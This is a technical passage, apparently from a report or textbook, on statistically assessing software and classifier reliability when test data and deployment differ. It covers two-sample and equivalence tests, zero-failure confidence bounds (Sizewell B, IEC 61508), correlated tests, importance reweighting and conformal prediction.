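Dividing inputs into bins works for a few recorded conditions but not for photographs, as the CIFAR-10 example showed. An assessor who has a sample of test images and a sample of images from deployment can use a two-sample test to check whether both came from the same distribution.

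A kernel test needs a measure of similarity between two inputs, which typically equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average similarity within the test sample + average similarity within the deployment sample − 2 × average similarity between them

If the test and deployment samples come from the same distribution, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is close to zero. To judge whether the MMD is too large, a program pools the inputs, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD for each split. The samples differ significantly if their original MMD is larger than 95% of the recalculated values.

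A classifier test trains a model on half the data to guess whether an input came from testing or deployment. If the model beats chance on the other half, the samples differ. The test can detect complicated differences, and the inputs that the model classifies most easily may show the assessor what has changed. But training the model leaves only half the data for the test itself. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) advises using the model's continuous score instead of its yes-or-no answers, because the power of the paper's version of the test depends on how well the model ranks inputs.

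The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data*, ran tests on 50 artificial two-sample problems, with 200 points in each sample, and found no method reliable for all of them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was the best overall, with an average power of 90% in two dimensions and 82% in five. A test based on each point's five nearest neighbours averaged 63% in two dimensions and 54% in five. Rolke adjusted every problem so that the best method would detect the difference about 80% to 90% of the time, so these figures rank the tests but don't predict their power on real data.

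Power falls with dimension because unchanged features add noise without adding to the difference between the distributions. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) uses a benchmark in which five features shift by 0.3 standard deviations and the rest stay the same. With ten features, the average squared distance between two points is 20 if they come from the same distribution and 20.45 if they don't. With 100 features and the same shift, the averages would be 200 and 200.45, and random variation in the squared distances would be about three times as large. The paper's own 100-feature experiment uses a larger shift of 0.5.

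Sample size matters just as much. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), every test had a power below 21% on one standard benchmark with 90 points per sample. With 270 points per sample, the best test reached 93%, and the classifier tests trailed the better kernel tests. Assessors often have thousands of test inputs but few from deployment. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) found that using all the inputs is better than discarding test inputs until the samples are equal in size.

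An assessor can first reduce each image to a few features, as with the autoencoders described earlier. This raises the test's power to detect differences that survive the reduction but hides the others. Adding the correct labels to the comparison may still miss concept shift. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (2026) shows that when one part of the data has very many dimensions, MMD can compare only the other part. For images and labels, the test would then compare how often each label occurs and miss a change in which images get which label.

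Two-sample tests can also be too sensitive. If the deployment cameras save their images in a slightly different format, a classifier may tell the samples apart perfectly, even though the difference has no effect on failures.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A statistical test with 20% power will fail to detect a real mismatch between the test sample and deployment four times out of five. "No significant difference" may therefore mean only that the assessor collected too little data, and a developer who wants a pass has a reason to collect less. An assessor who reports a pass should at least state how large a mismatch the test would probably have detected.

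Checking one condition at a time is weak evidence too. In one of Rolke's examples, the points should be spread evenly over a square, but the sample has an added stripe, arranged so that each coordinate alone is still uniform and no test on a single coordinate can detect the difference. With 250 points, a chi-squared test on a 5 × 5 grid detected it about 95% of the time, while a quick two-dimensional version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected it 40% of the time. Grids become impractical beyond two dimensions because the number of bins grows too quickly. The collision-avoidance study compared each input separately, so even perfect ratings would not have shown how often, say, a short distance and a high closing speed occur together.

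Checking every pair of conditions isn't enough either, because the test set can still lack a combination of three. Suppose night, rain and heavy traffic each occur half the time in real use, independently of each other. A test set could be split equally among four kinds of scenario: none of the three conditions, only night and rain, only night and heavy traffic, and only rain and heavy traffic. Each condition would then appear in half the scenarios and each pair in a quarter, as in real use. But the test set would contain no rainy nights with heavy traffic, which make up one eighth of real use.

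No test can compare features that nobody recorded. The ticket-machine declaration states that it has no data on regional accents, so an assessor could match noise, sex and time of day exactly and still have too few speakers with Bavarian accents. A test on the raw recordings might detect the difference, but only if the assessor had recordings from actual use and enough statistical power. Random sampling from the real environment protects against unrecorded differences better than any later check, because it tends to get all the proportions right, including those of features nobody considered.

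### Making the assessor prove a match

An ordinary test of fit assumes a match until the data prove otherwise. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out two consequences. A small sample can pass through lack of power, while a very large one will practically always fail, because no real distribution matches a model exactly. Equivalence testing, which became established in comparisons of cheaper drugs with existing ones, starts from the opposite assumption:

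Assumption to disprove: D(P, Q) ≥ θ

D measures the distance between the test and deployment distributions, and θ is the largest mismatch the assessor will accept. The assessor may claim a match only if the data rule out D ≥ θ, using a test that wrongly claims a match at most, say, 5% of the time.

For a single share, the standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the share is too low and one for whether it is too high. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. In the ticket-machine example, suppose the margin is five percentage points either side of the declared 30%.

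| Noisy requests | Chi-squared test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 100 | Passes | 25.3% to 40.7% | Match not shown |
| 330 of 1,000 | Fails | 30.6% to 35.4% | Match not shown |
| 3,300 of 10,000 | Fails | 32.2% to 33.8% | Match shown |

Each sample has 33% noisy requests. The chi-squared test accepts only the smallest sample, which is the least informative. The equivalence test accepts only the largest, so a developer who wants to claim a match has a reason to collect more data.

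Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions by using MMD, or a related distance when the profile is a known formula. They offer two ways to calculate the threshold. A normal approximation can produce too many false matches when the sample or the margin is small. Resampling the data controls that error rate better but has less power. Resampling is the better choice for a safety claim, because a false match is more dangerous than a missed one.

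Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, also allow a tolerance, but their test assumes that the distributions are within it until the data show otherwise. Very large samples therefore don't fail over trivial differences, but small samples can pass even when the true difference exceeds the tolerance, so a pass doesn't prove a match.

The hardest part of equivalence testing is choosing the margin θ. Zhou and colleagues found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easy they are to tell apart, so a margin in units of MMD has no obvious meaning. They rescale the distance to reduce this problem, and suggest setting the margin from a pair of datasets whose difference is already known to be acceptable. Liu and Gandy propose a margin just large enough for the test to reach a chosen power. This is convenient, but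 a smaller sample would get a wider margin.

An assessor can do better by working back from the claim. The upper bound on the recogniser's failure rate is 4.1% and the limit is 5%, which leaves 0.9 percentage points. If the recogniser fails ten points more often in noise than in quiet, each extra point of noisy requests adds 0.1 points to the failure rate, so the share of noisy requests could rise by about nine points before the bound reached the limit. A margin of five points on that share leaves some room for error in these estimates.

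## How much does a mismatch weaken a confidence bound?

That margin depends on how much more often the recogniser fails in noise than in quiet. Software that shuts down nuclear reactors has to pass thousands of tests without failing, so its assessors have no failures to compare. They need another way to work out how much a wrong operational profile could weaken the bound.

### What IEC 61508 assumes

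IEC 61508 gives guidance on statistical testing in Annex D of its Part 7. For a system that acts only on demand, IEC (2000) lists five prerequisites for the zero-failure calculation:

1. The test inputs have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
2. The test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
3. Testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
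4. There are more than 100 tests.
5. No test fails.

The annex also lets developers count past use at other sites as evidence if the operational profile there is "similar" and other conditions are met. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) object in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the two distributions must be identical, and they call the annex's information sparse and sometimes misleading. The chair of the German committee that mirrors IEC's work wrote in a mailing-list message, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that almost everyone agreed the annex was not enough but many disagreed about what to add. Voting on the third edition of Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D among the changes.

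### The tests at Sizewell B

The reactor software that had to handle 5,000 simulated demands was the primary protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Bishop and colleagues recount that the original requirement was a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the software because of the quality of its development and extensive analysis of its code. The statistical tests came after the reactor was licensed.

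Each demand simulated an event such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, with the resulting changes in temperature, pressure and other readings. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, pointed out that a simulator's readings must be ones the plant could have produced and must have the same distribution as in operation.

The tests ran on only one of the system's four divisions, which vote on whether to shut the reactor down. *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows that it does not matter which division is tested if all four run the same software, because they then share the same defects.

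With 5,000 tests and no failures, the 99% bound is 4.605/5,000, or about 0.00092. This is only 8% below the limit of 0.001, so even a small mismatch could matter.

### Why the largest ratio sets the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how far the bound can rise when the frequencies change. Suppose an assessor runs N tests without a failure, n_i of them in class i, so that p_i = n_i/N. If r_i is the unknown failure rate in class i, the probability that every test passes is

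Π (1 − r_i)^(n_i)

The assessor rules out any set of failure rates for which this probability is below α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The confidence bound is the largest value of R_Q = Σ q_i r_i among the sets that remain. Because 1 − r is never greater than e^(−r), all of those sets satisfy a simpler condition:

Σ n_i r_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side is a fixed budget of about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Raising r_i uses up the budget in proportion to n_i and raises R_Q in proportion to q_i. The largest R_Q therefore comes from spending the whole budget on the class with the highest q_i/n_i and assuming that the system never fails in any other class. This gives

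R_Q ≤ max(q_i/n_i) × ln(1/α) = max(q_i/p_i) × ln(1/α)/N

The term ln(1/α)/N is the ordinary bound for a matching profile, so a mismatch multiplies that bound by at most the largest ratio q_i/p_i. If the largest ratio is 2, the N tests give a bound at least as tight as N/2 tests drawn from the new profile would. An assessor could get the same result by discarding surplus tests until the rest had the new proportions. Bishop and Povyakalo note that earlier researchers had suggested this without formally justifying it.

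At Sizewell B, a class that made up 10% of the tests but 11% of real demands would have a ratio of 1.1. That mismatch alone would raise the 99% bound to about 0.00101, just above the limit.

Any mismatch between the class frequencies weakens this bound, even a shift towards easier conditions. Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so when one class becomes rarer, another must become more common, and its ratio exceeds 1. The assessor can't tell from tests without failures which classes are easier, and so can't assume that the shift lowers the failure rate. Reweighting, which the next section covers, doesn't help by itself because every measured failure rate is zero, so any weighted average of them is also zero.

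The rule also works for failures per hour if the assessor replaces n_i with the hours of failure-free testing in each condition. Suppose a train runs for 1,000 test hours without a failure, 10 of them in fog. On a line that also has fog 1% of the time, the 95% bound is 0.003 failures per hour. On a line with fog 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05/10 × 3.0, or 0.015 failures per hour.

### A worked example

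Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the rule with 3,000 failure-free tests over five classes. They then move ten percentage points of demand from class five to class three.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share of demands after the shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1 |
| Two | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1 |
| Three | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51 |
| Four | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1 |
| Five | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 |

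Before the shift, the 95% bound is about 0.001. Afterwards, the formula gives 0.051 and an exact calculation gives 0.040. The formula is less accurate here because its approximation is rough for a class with only six tests. The exact figure comes from class three, where a system that failed on 39% of demands would still pass all six tests 5% of the time, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%.

Moving ten percentage points from class four to class five instead would give a largest ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a bound of 0.0012. Both shifts produce a total variation distance of 0.1 between testing and use, but the earlier one makes the bound 40 times larger, while this one raises it by a fifth.

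### Adding tests to rare classes

An assessor who suspects that a class is more common in use than in the profile can test it more. To allow for an increase of Δ in the class's frequency, the assessor adds N × Δ tests of that class, where N is the original number of tests. With 3,000 original tests and an increase of ten percentage points, that is 300 extra tests. The table shows the 95% bounds when the ten points come from class five.

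| Tests | Total | Class three gains ten points | Class one gains ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 0.040 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in class three | 3,300 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Adding 300 tests to class three requires 10% more testing and removes the largest risk, but doesn't protect against growth in class one. For that remaining risk, Bishop and Povyakalo print an exact bound of 0.00223, but their formula gives 0.00226, which fits the 2.3-fold increase in their text. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the bound at 0.001 as long as no class gains more than ten points.

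That protection takes 50% more tests. If the profile had been right, the bound would have been 0.00067 with all 4,500 tests run in the expected proportions, and 0.00083 with the extra tests spread equally.

A plan that needs fewer tests sets a minimum number for each class. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving at least five tests to each of 50 very rare classes would add at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. They call this increase fairly modest, but the protection is also modest, because five tests out of 4,600 keep the original bound only while the class stays below about 0.11% of demands.

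If the assessor knows only that no class will exceed some share q_max of demands, every class needs (q_max/limit) × ln(1/α) tests. With five classes, a q_max of 60% and a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, each class needs 1,798 tests, for a total of 8,990. If the test distribution matched the operational profile, about 3,000 tests would be enough.

Proof can replace some of this testing. If engineers prove that the system never fails on a class of inputs, its failure rate there stays zero however common the class becomes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines proof with random testing to support a limit of one failure in a billion runs. Testing alone would need about three billion failure-free runs to support that limit at 95% confidence. If proofs covered all but 0.1% of expected use, about three million failure-free runs in the unproven part would be enough. But this calculation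 assumes that the operational distribution is known exactly. If the unproven part received 1% of use instead of 0.1%, the bound would be ten times higher.

### Classes with no tests

A class with no tests, like the untested cells described earlier, can add up to its frequency q_i to the overall failure rate. The class's own failure rate doesn't affect the probability that every test passes, so testing other classes can't reduce that maximum.

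Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of an untested class. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job and shows its internal data. Records of normal operation usually leave this mode out, and a new customer may not know the combination. If that combination occurs occasionally in the customer's own application, the software will fail each time, even though the inputs otherwise match the records exactly.

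They conclude that "identical" must be taken literally. This is right for the simple zero-failure formula, but Bishop and Povyakalo's result relaxes the requirement. An assessor can accept a weaker bound if the frequency of a tested class differs, and can tolerate an untested class if it is rare enough. An untested class that makes up 1 in 100,000 demands adds at most 0.00001 to the probability of failure per demand, which is 1% of the Sizewell B limit.

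The assessor still has to know that the class exists to be able to limit its frequency. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. An assessor relying on the developer's account would not have listed "GPS unavailable" as a separate class.

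### When tests are not independent

IEC's requirement for independent tests is reasonable for a reactor protection system, which normally resets after each shutdown and so starts every test from the same state. Restarting other software may not make its tests independent. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, to help generate random numbers, so data from one run can carry over to the next.

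Dependence is much stronger in recordings from vehicles. Suppose testers make 100 drives and record 100 camera frames on each. If a detector misses an obstacle in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next one too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two frames from the same drive, b the number of frames per drive and n the total number of frames. The variance of the measured failure rate is then

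r(1 − r)/n × [1 + (b − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is called the design effect. It equals 1 for independent frames, and each of the b − 1 other frames from the same drive adds ρ. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves this formula for a single group of equally correlated trials. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 10,000 frames carry about as much information on the average failure rate as 917 independent ones.

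Recording more frames on the same drives hardly helps, because each drive counts for at most 1/ρ, or ten, independent frames. With 1,000 frames per drive, the effective sample size rises only to 991. Keeping the total at 10,000 frames but spreading them over 1,000 drives raises it to 5,263. *Precision, time, and cost* describes the same principle in emergency surveys, where more clusters with fewer observations in each should give a more precise estimate for the same total.

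An effective sample size is less useful when no test has failed, because the results then contain no information about the correlation ρ. The assessor has to take ρ from another system or assume a value, and the bound depends heavily on that choice.

| What the assessor counts | Number | 95% bound on the frame failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, as if independent | 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| Effective frames, assuming ρ = 0.1 | 917 | 0.0033 |
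| Drives | 100 | 0.030 |

Counting drives is the safest choice because it requires no assumption about correlation within a drive. If 100 independent drives contain no failures, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that at most 3% of such drives would contain one. When all drives have the same number of frames, the share of frames that fail can't be higher than the share of drives with a failure. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) apply the same principle to medical data in *Model validation in machine learning*, counting 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people.

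Tests of language models can have the same problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses tests that use prompts designed to make a model produce harmful output. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes the same 299 failure-free tests as before, so AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough. However, the trials must be approximately independent for this calculation to hold. If a benchmark of that size instead contained ten variations on each of 52 requests, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it would be equivalent to only about 95 independent prompts.

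A mismatch also weakens the bound more when tests are dependent. If the six class-three tests in the earlier example were small variations on one event, they might count as a single test. A system that failed on 95% of class-three demands would pass one test 5% of the time, so the bound after the shift would be 0.097 instead of 0.040. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats dependence with Bayesian methods, which a later section covers.

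### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The bound of 0.040 assumes that all the undetected failures are in one class, the one whose frequency has risen most relative to its tests. An engineer could reasonably consider this unlikely, especially after 2,994 successful tests in the other classes.

But software failures tend to cluster. A mistake in the code for one kind of event can make the system fail on every such event and on nothing else. In the chemical study, for example, one model's failures clustered on a single substance. A profile is also most likely to be wrong by a large factor for rare classes, because there are few records of them. Those classes also get the fewest tests when testers follow the profile.

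In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) defend a similar worst case for systems with several redundant components. They acknowledge that it may look too pessimistic but argue that it represents credible extremes, such as two components that share the same fault.

Less cautious formulas can give too low a bound. Ehrenberger proposed ln(1/α) × Σ q_i²/n_i, which amounts to spreading the budget over the classes in proportion to their use. Bishop and Povyakalo report 0.00207 for the example after the shift, but they appear to have left out the factor ln(1/α) and kept class five at 50%. The correct value is about 0.0060, still less than a sixth of the exact bound. A system that failed on 20% of class-three demands and no others would have a failure rate of 0.020, yet it would pass all 3,000 tests 26% of the time. Ehrenberger's formula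 would therefore give too low a bound in 26% of assessments of such a system, although it is supposed to do so in at most 5%.

Worst-case reasoning can still give very conservative results. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a failure rate is below some value but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails. If the expert's value is 1 in 100,000, the probability of failure on the next demand could then be just over 1%, about a thousand times higher. They call this conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until extensive failure-free operation supports the expert's judgement.

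The objection is strongest when engineers have evidence that the classes behave alike. If the same code handled classes three and five alike, the assessor could merge them. The merged class would make up 50.2% of both the tests and the demands, so the shift between them would no longer affect the bound. The assumption that the classes behave alike is the uniformity hypothesis from Wiesbrock's method. It needs support from an analysis of the code, because the six class-three tests would be consistent with a failure rate of either 0% or 39%.

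Without such evidence, an engineer who finds 39% implausible can run more class-three tests. Thirty failure-free tests in total would lower the 95% limit on that class's failure rate to 9.5%, and 300 would lower it to 1%.

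## Can a known mismatch be corrected by reweighting?

The worst-case bound uses the deployment frequencies only to find the class with the largest ratio q_i/p_i. If some tests have failed, an assessor can use all the ratios to correct the estimated failure rate itself. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

The density ratio of an input x is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The assessor multiplies each test result by its density ratio and takes the average over the N test inputs:

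estimated R_Q = (1/N) Σ w(x_j) f(x_j)

Because P(x) w(x) = Q(x), the average of w(x) f(x) under the test distribution is Σ Q(x) f(x), the failure rate in deployment, R_Q. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals R_Q.

Wiesbrock points out that both cat-and-dog testers would have found the German figure if they had weighted their results. The first tester saw 15 failures on 100 dogs and 45 on 900 cats. Dogs make up 10% of the first tester's photographs but 3/7 of German ones, so each dog gets a weight of 4.286 and each cat 0.635. The weighted failures add up to 92.9 per 1,000, or 9.3%. The second tester's weights are 0.476 for dogs and 5.714 for cats, and the result is again 9.3%.

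### When the conditions fail

Reweighting changes how much each result counts but not the result itself. It therefore works only under covariate shift or, when the weights are assigned by class, if the failure rate within each class stays the same. Suppose German owners photograph their dogs in worse light than the testers did, and the classifier fails on 25% of those pictures instead of 15%. The true failure rate is then 13.6%, but the weighted estimate stays at 9.3% even if the testers take more photographs in the better light.

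Reweighting requires that every input that occurs in deployment also be possible in testing. A tester who photographed only cats would give each one a weight of 4/7 and estimate a failure rate of 2.9%, as if the classifier never failed on dogs. The self-normalised estimate, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, would give 5%, as if the classifier failed as often on dogs as on cats.

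Finally, the assessor has to know the ratios. If the assessor estimates the share of dogs from 49 German photographs, 21 of which show dogs, the 95% interval for that share is about 29% to 57%. The overall failure rate could then be between 7.9% and 10.7%, even if the assessor knew the failure rates for dogs and cats exactly.

For whole images, the classifier from a two-sample test can also supply the ratios. If it was trained on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from deployment, that input's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. But a classifier that separates the two samples perfectly gives ratios of zero or infinity, which are useless as weights.

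Even with exact ratios, reweighting can be impractical when many features shift at once. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* shows that a reliable estimate takes roughly e^D samples in the worst case, where D is the KL divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution. Shifting one normally distributed feature by one standard deviation gives D = 0.5, and the divergences of independent features add up. Ten such features therefore require about 150 samples, and 40 require about 485 million.

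### Effective sample size

Large weights make an estimate less precise because a few results dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is again an effective sample size, this time calculated from the weights:

effective sample size = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are the same. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes it as the amount of information in the weighted samples. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size instead of the square root of N. The table gives the effective sample size for Bishop and Povyakalo's five classes after the shift.

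| Class | Tests | Weight | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 234 | 1 | 234 | 234 |
| Two | 540 | 1 | 540 | 540 |
| Three | 6 | 51 | 306 | 15,606 |
| Four | 720 | 1 | 720 | 720 |
| Five | 1,500 | 0.8 | 1,200 | 960 |
| Total | 3,000 | | 3,000 | 18,060 |

The effective sample size is 3,000²/18,060, or about 498. Six tests contribute 86% of the squared weights, so they account for nearly all the loss.

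Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace the formula to a 1992 approximation and argue that it is often a poor one. The same weighted sample can be good for estimating one quantity and disastrous for another, but the formula uses only the weights. For the two cat-and-dog testers, it even ranks the samples in the wrong order:

| | Effective sample size | Random German photographs needed for the same precision |
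|---|---|---|
| First tester (100 dogs, 900 cats) | 455 | 335 |
| Second tester (900 dogs, 100 cats) | 288 | 465 |

The second tester's weights are more uneven, but that sample has more dogs, whose results vary more and so need more tests.

### Why 498 tests do not give a bound

If no test fails, the weighted estimate is zero, and the valid worst-case bound for these tests is 4.0%. An assessor who instead put the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula would get a 95% bound of 3.0/498, or 0.6%, which is too low.

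The zero-failure formula would be right for 498 demands drawn from deployment, because about 51 of them would belong to class three. The actual test had only six chances to catch a fault confined to that class. Suppose the system fails on 10% of class-three demands and on nothing else, so its failure rate in deployment is 1.02%. These are the possible results:

| Failures in the six class-three tests | Probability | Weighted estimate of the failure rate |
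|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 0% |
| 1 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 2 or more | 11% | 3.4% or more |

The average estimate is 1.02%, so the method is unbiased. But 53% of assessments would have no failures, and their claimed bound of 0.6% would be too low. A 95% bound should be too low in at most 5% of assessments.

A Bayesian estimate stays above zero even when no test fails. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) uses one to decide where automated vehicles need more tests when their operational profile changes. After t_i failure-free tests, a class's failure rate is estimated as 1/(2 + t_i), and these estimates are then weighted by the new profile. For the five classes, the weighted estimate is 0.16% before the shift and 1.4% after it. Another 300 failure-free class-three tests would bring it back to 0.16%. This estimate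 is an expected value, not a confidence bound, and it depends on treating every failure rate as equally likely before testing.

### Testing unevenly on purpose

Testers can also create a mismatch deliberately to learn more from each test, then correct for it with weights they know because they chose them. In stratified sampling, they fix the number of tests n_i in each class and estimate the failure rate as Σ q_i r_i, where r_i is the measured failure rate in class i. The estimate is most precise when n_i is proportional to q_i √(r_i(1 − r_i)), a rule called Neyman allocation.

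Suppose 10% of inputs are hard and fail 20% of the time, while the rest fail 0.1% of the time. Neyman allocation puts 58% of the tests in the hard class, and estimates the overall failure rate as precisely as 4.4 times as many randomly drawn tests would. But testers would have to know the failure rates beforehand to allocate the tests this way.

Classifiers usually report a confidence in each answer, which can serve as a rough substitute. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) proposed DeepEST, a program that picks 200 inputs from a large unlabelled set for people to label. Four picks in five favour inputs that look likely to fail, because the classifier's confidence is low or because they are unlike its training data, and the fifth is random. The program then divides each failure by the probability of picking that input. The table compares random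 selection with the version of DeepEST that uses both signals, over 30 repetitions.

| Network and images | True accuracy | Failures found at random | Failures found by DeepEST | Random tests needed to match 200 DeepEST tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 99.1% | 1.9 | 11.9 | about 1,570 |
| LeNet5, digits | 98.7% | 2.8 | 24.1 | about 3,360 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 70.8 | about 560 |
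| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 24.9 | about 100 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 108.7 | about 140 |

The last column is calculated from the published ratios of squared error, which are rough because they come from only 30 repetitions. DeepEST needed far fewer tests than random selection on the digits, but its estimates were less precise than random selection's for both VGG16 networks. According to the paper's summary, DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods, but this version found just under twice as many as random selection on the last three networks.

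*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a larger comparison by the same researchers, tested eight selection methods on 11 networks and found that DeepEST's accuracy estimates were among the worst. Most of the other methods, including stratified sampling, estimated accuracy about as well as random selection. Their main advantage was finding failures. Picking digits with a probability proportional to one minus the classifier's confidence found about 70 failures in 200 tests, compared with 15 for random selection.

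These methods are weak when the classifier makes mistakes confidently. Suppose average confidence is 95%, and the classifier misreads one digit with 99.9% confidence. That digit has a weight of 0.05/0.001 = 50, so picking it once in 200 tests adds 25 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If the tests include no such digits, the estimate will be too low. One method in the 2024 comparison had such erratic errors that it sometimes did better with 50 tests than with 800. DeepEST's random picks limit this effect by keeping every weight at about 5 or less.

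All these savings also assume that the unlabelled inputs are representative of those seen in deployment. Both studies took their inputs from standard research datasets, so the experiments tested the sampling methods but not that assumption.

### Speeding up tests of automated vehicles

Crashes are so rare that a randomly chosen simulated drive almost never contains one. Developers can instead simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur on the road and give each crash a correspondingly small weight. In a tutorial on importance sampling, Sandia Labs describes orders-of-magnitude reductions in variance for rare events.

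Suppose another car cuts in sharply in 0.1% of encounters, and the automated vehicle crashes in 1% of those and never otherwise. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000, so seeing about 100 crashes would take 10 million random encounters. If half the simulated encounters are sharp cut-ins, it takes only 20,000, and each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. This is 500 times fewer simulations for the same precision. The effective sample size would be about 10,000, although the test estimates the crash rate about as precisely as 10 million random encounters would.

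The saving depends on the developers knowing where the crashes are. Suppose the vehicle also crashes in 1 in 100,000 of the encounters they considered safe, which doubles the true crash rate. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 simulations of such encounters contains a crash, and the estimate will then typically be half the true rate. If one does, its weight is about 2, and it raises the estimate to more than five times the true rate. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling, which can make an intractable problem easy, can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

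The frequency of sharp cut-ins has to be right as well. If they make up 0.2% of real encounters instead of 0.1%, the crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. The simulator must also reproduce how the vehicle would behave on the road, because reweighting cannot correct a wrong test result.

### Reweighting old results to a modelled ODD

Many projects already have test results, often from combinatorial testing. Wiesbrock proposes assigning each existing test to a class in the modelled ODD, then weighting it by the class's modelled frequency divided by that class's share of the tests. Labelling existing tests is usually easier than producing a new representative test set.

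A test set might have equal numbers of black dogs, other dogs, black cats and other cats, while in operation one dog in three and one cat in four is black (the cat figure is invented). Reweighting the test set to match operation gives the four groups weights of 0.57, 1.14, 0.57 and 1.71, respectively. The effective sample size is then 82% of the original, so a combinatorial test can still be useful for estimating a failure rate.

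Reweighting requires old tests in every class that occurs with non-negligible frequency, but the classes must also be fine enough that the failure rate is the same throughout each one (the uniformity hypothesis). In the railway model, 500 old scenes would leave at least 652 of the 1,152 possible weather combinations untested. Merging light and heavy rain into one class would fill some of the gaps but could violate the hypothesis. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results, so the assessor has to recalculate it.

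### Conformal prediction under a shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers, rather than just one, that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee requires the calibration data and the inputs in use to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

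In the split version, the assessor sets aside labelled examples and gives each a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. With 500 examples and a 5% allowance for misses, the threshold is the 476th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new input is exchangeable with the 500 examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least 476/501, or 95%.

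The weighted version handles covariate shift by counting each calibration score in proportion to its density ratio. The new input's right answer is unknown, so its weight is assigned to an infinitely bad score. Suppose the calibration weights total 500 and the new input has a weight of 51, like a class-three demand. Its share of the total is 51/551, or 9.3%. This exceeds the 5% allowance, so the prediction set must include every possible answer. Such a set is useless as a prediction, but it avoids the false reassurance of a zero estimate.

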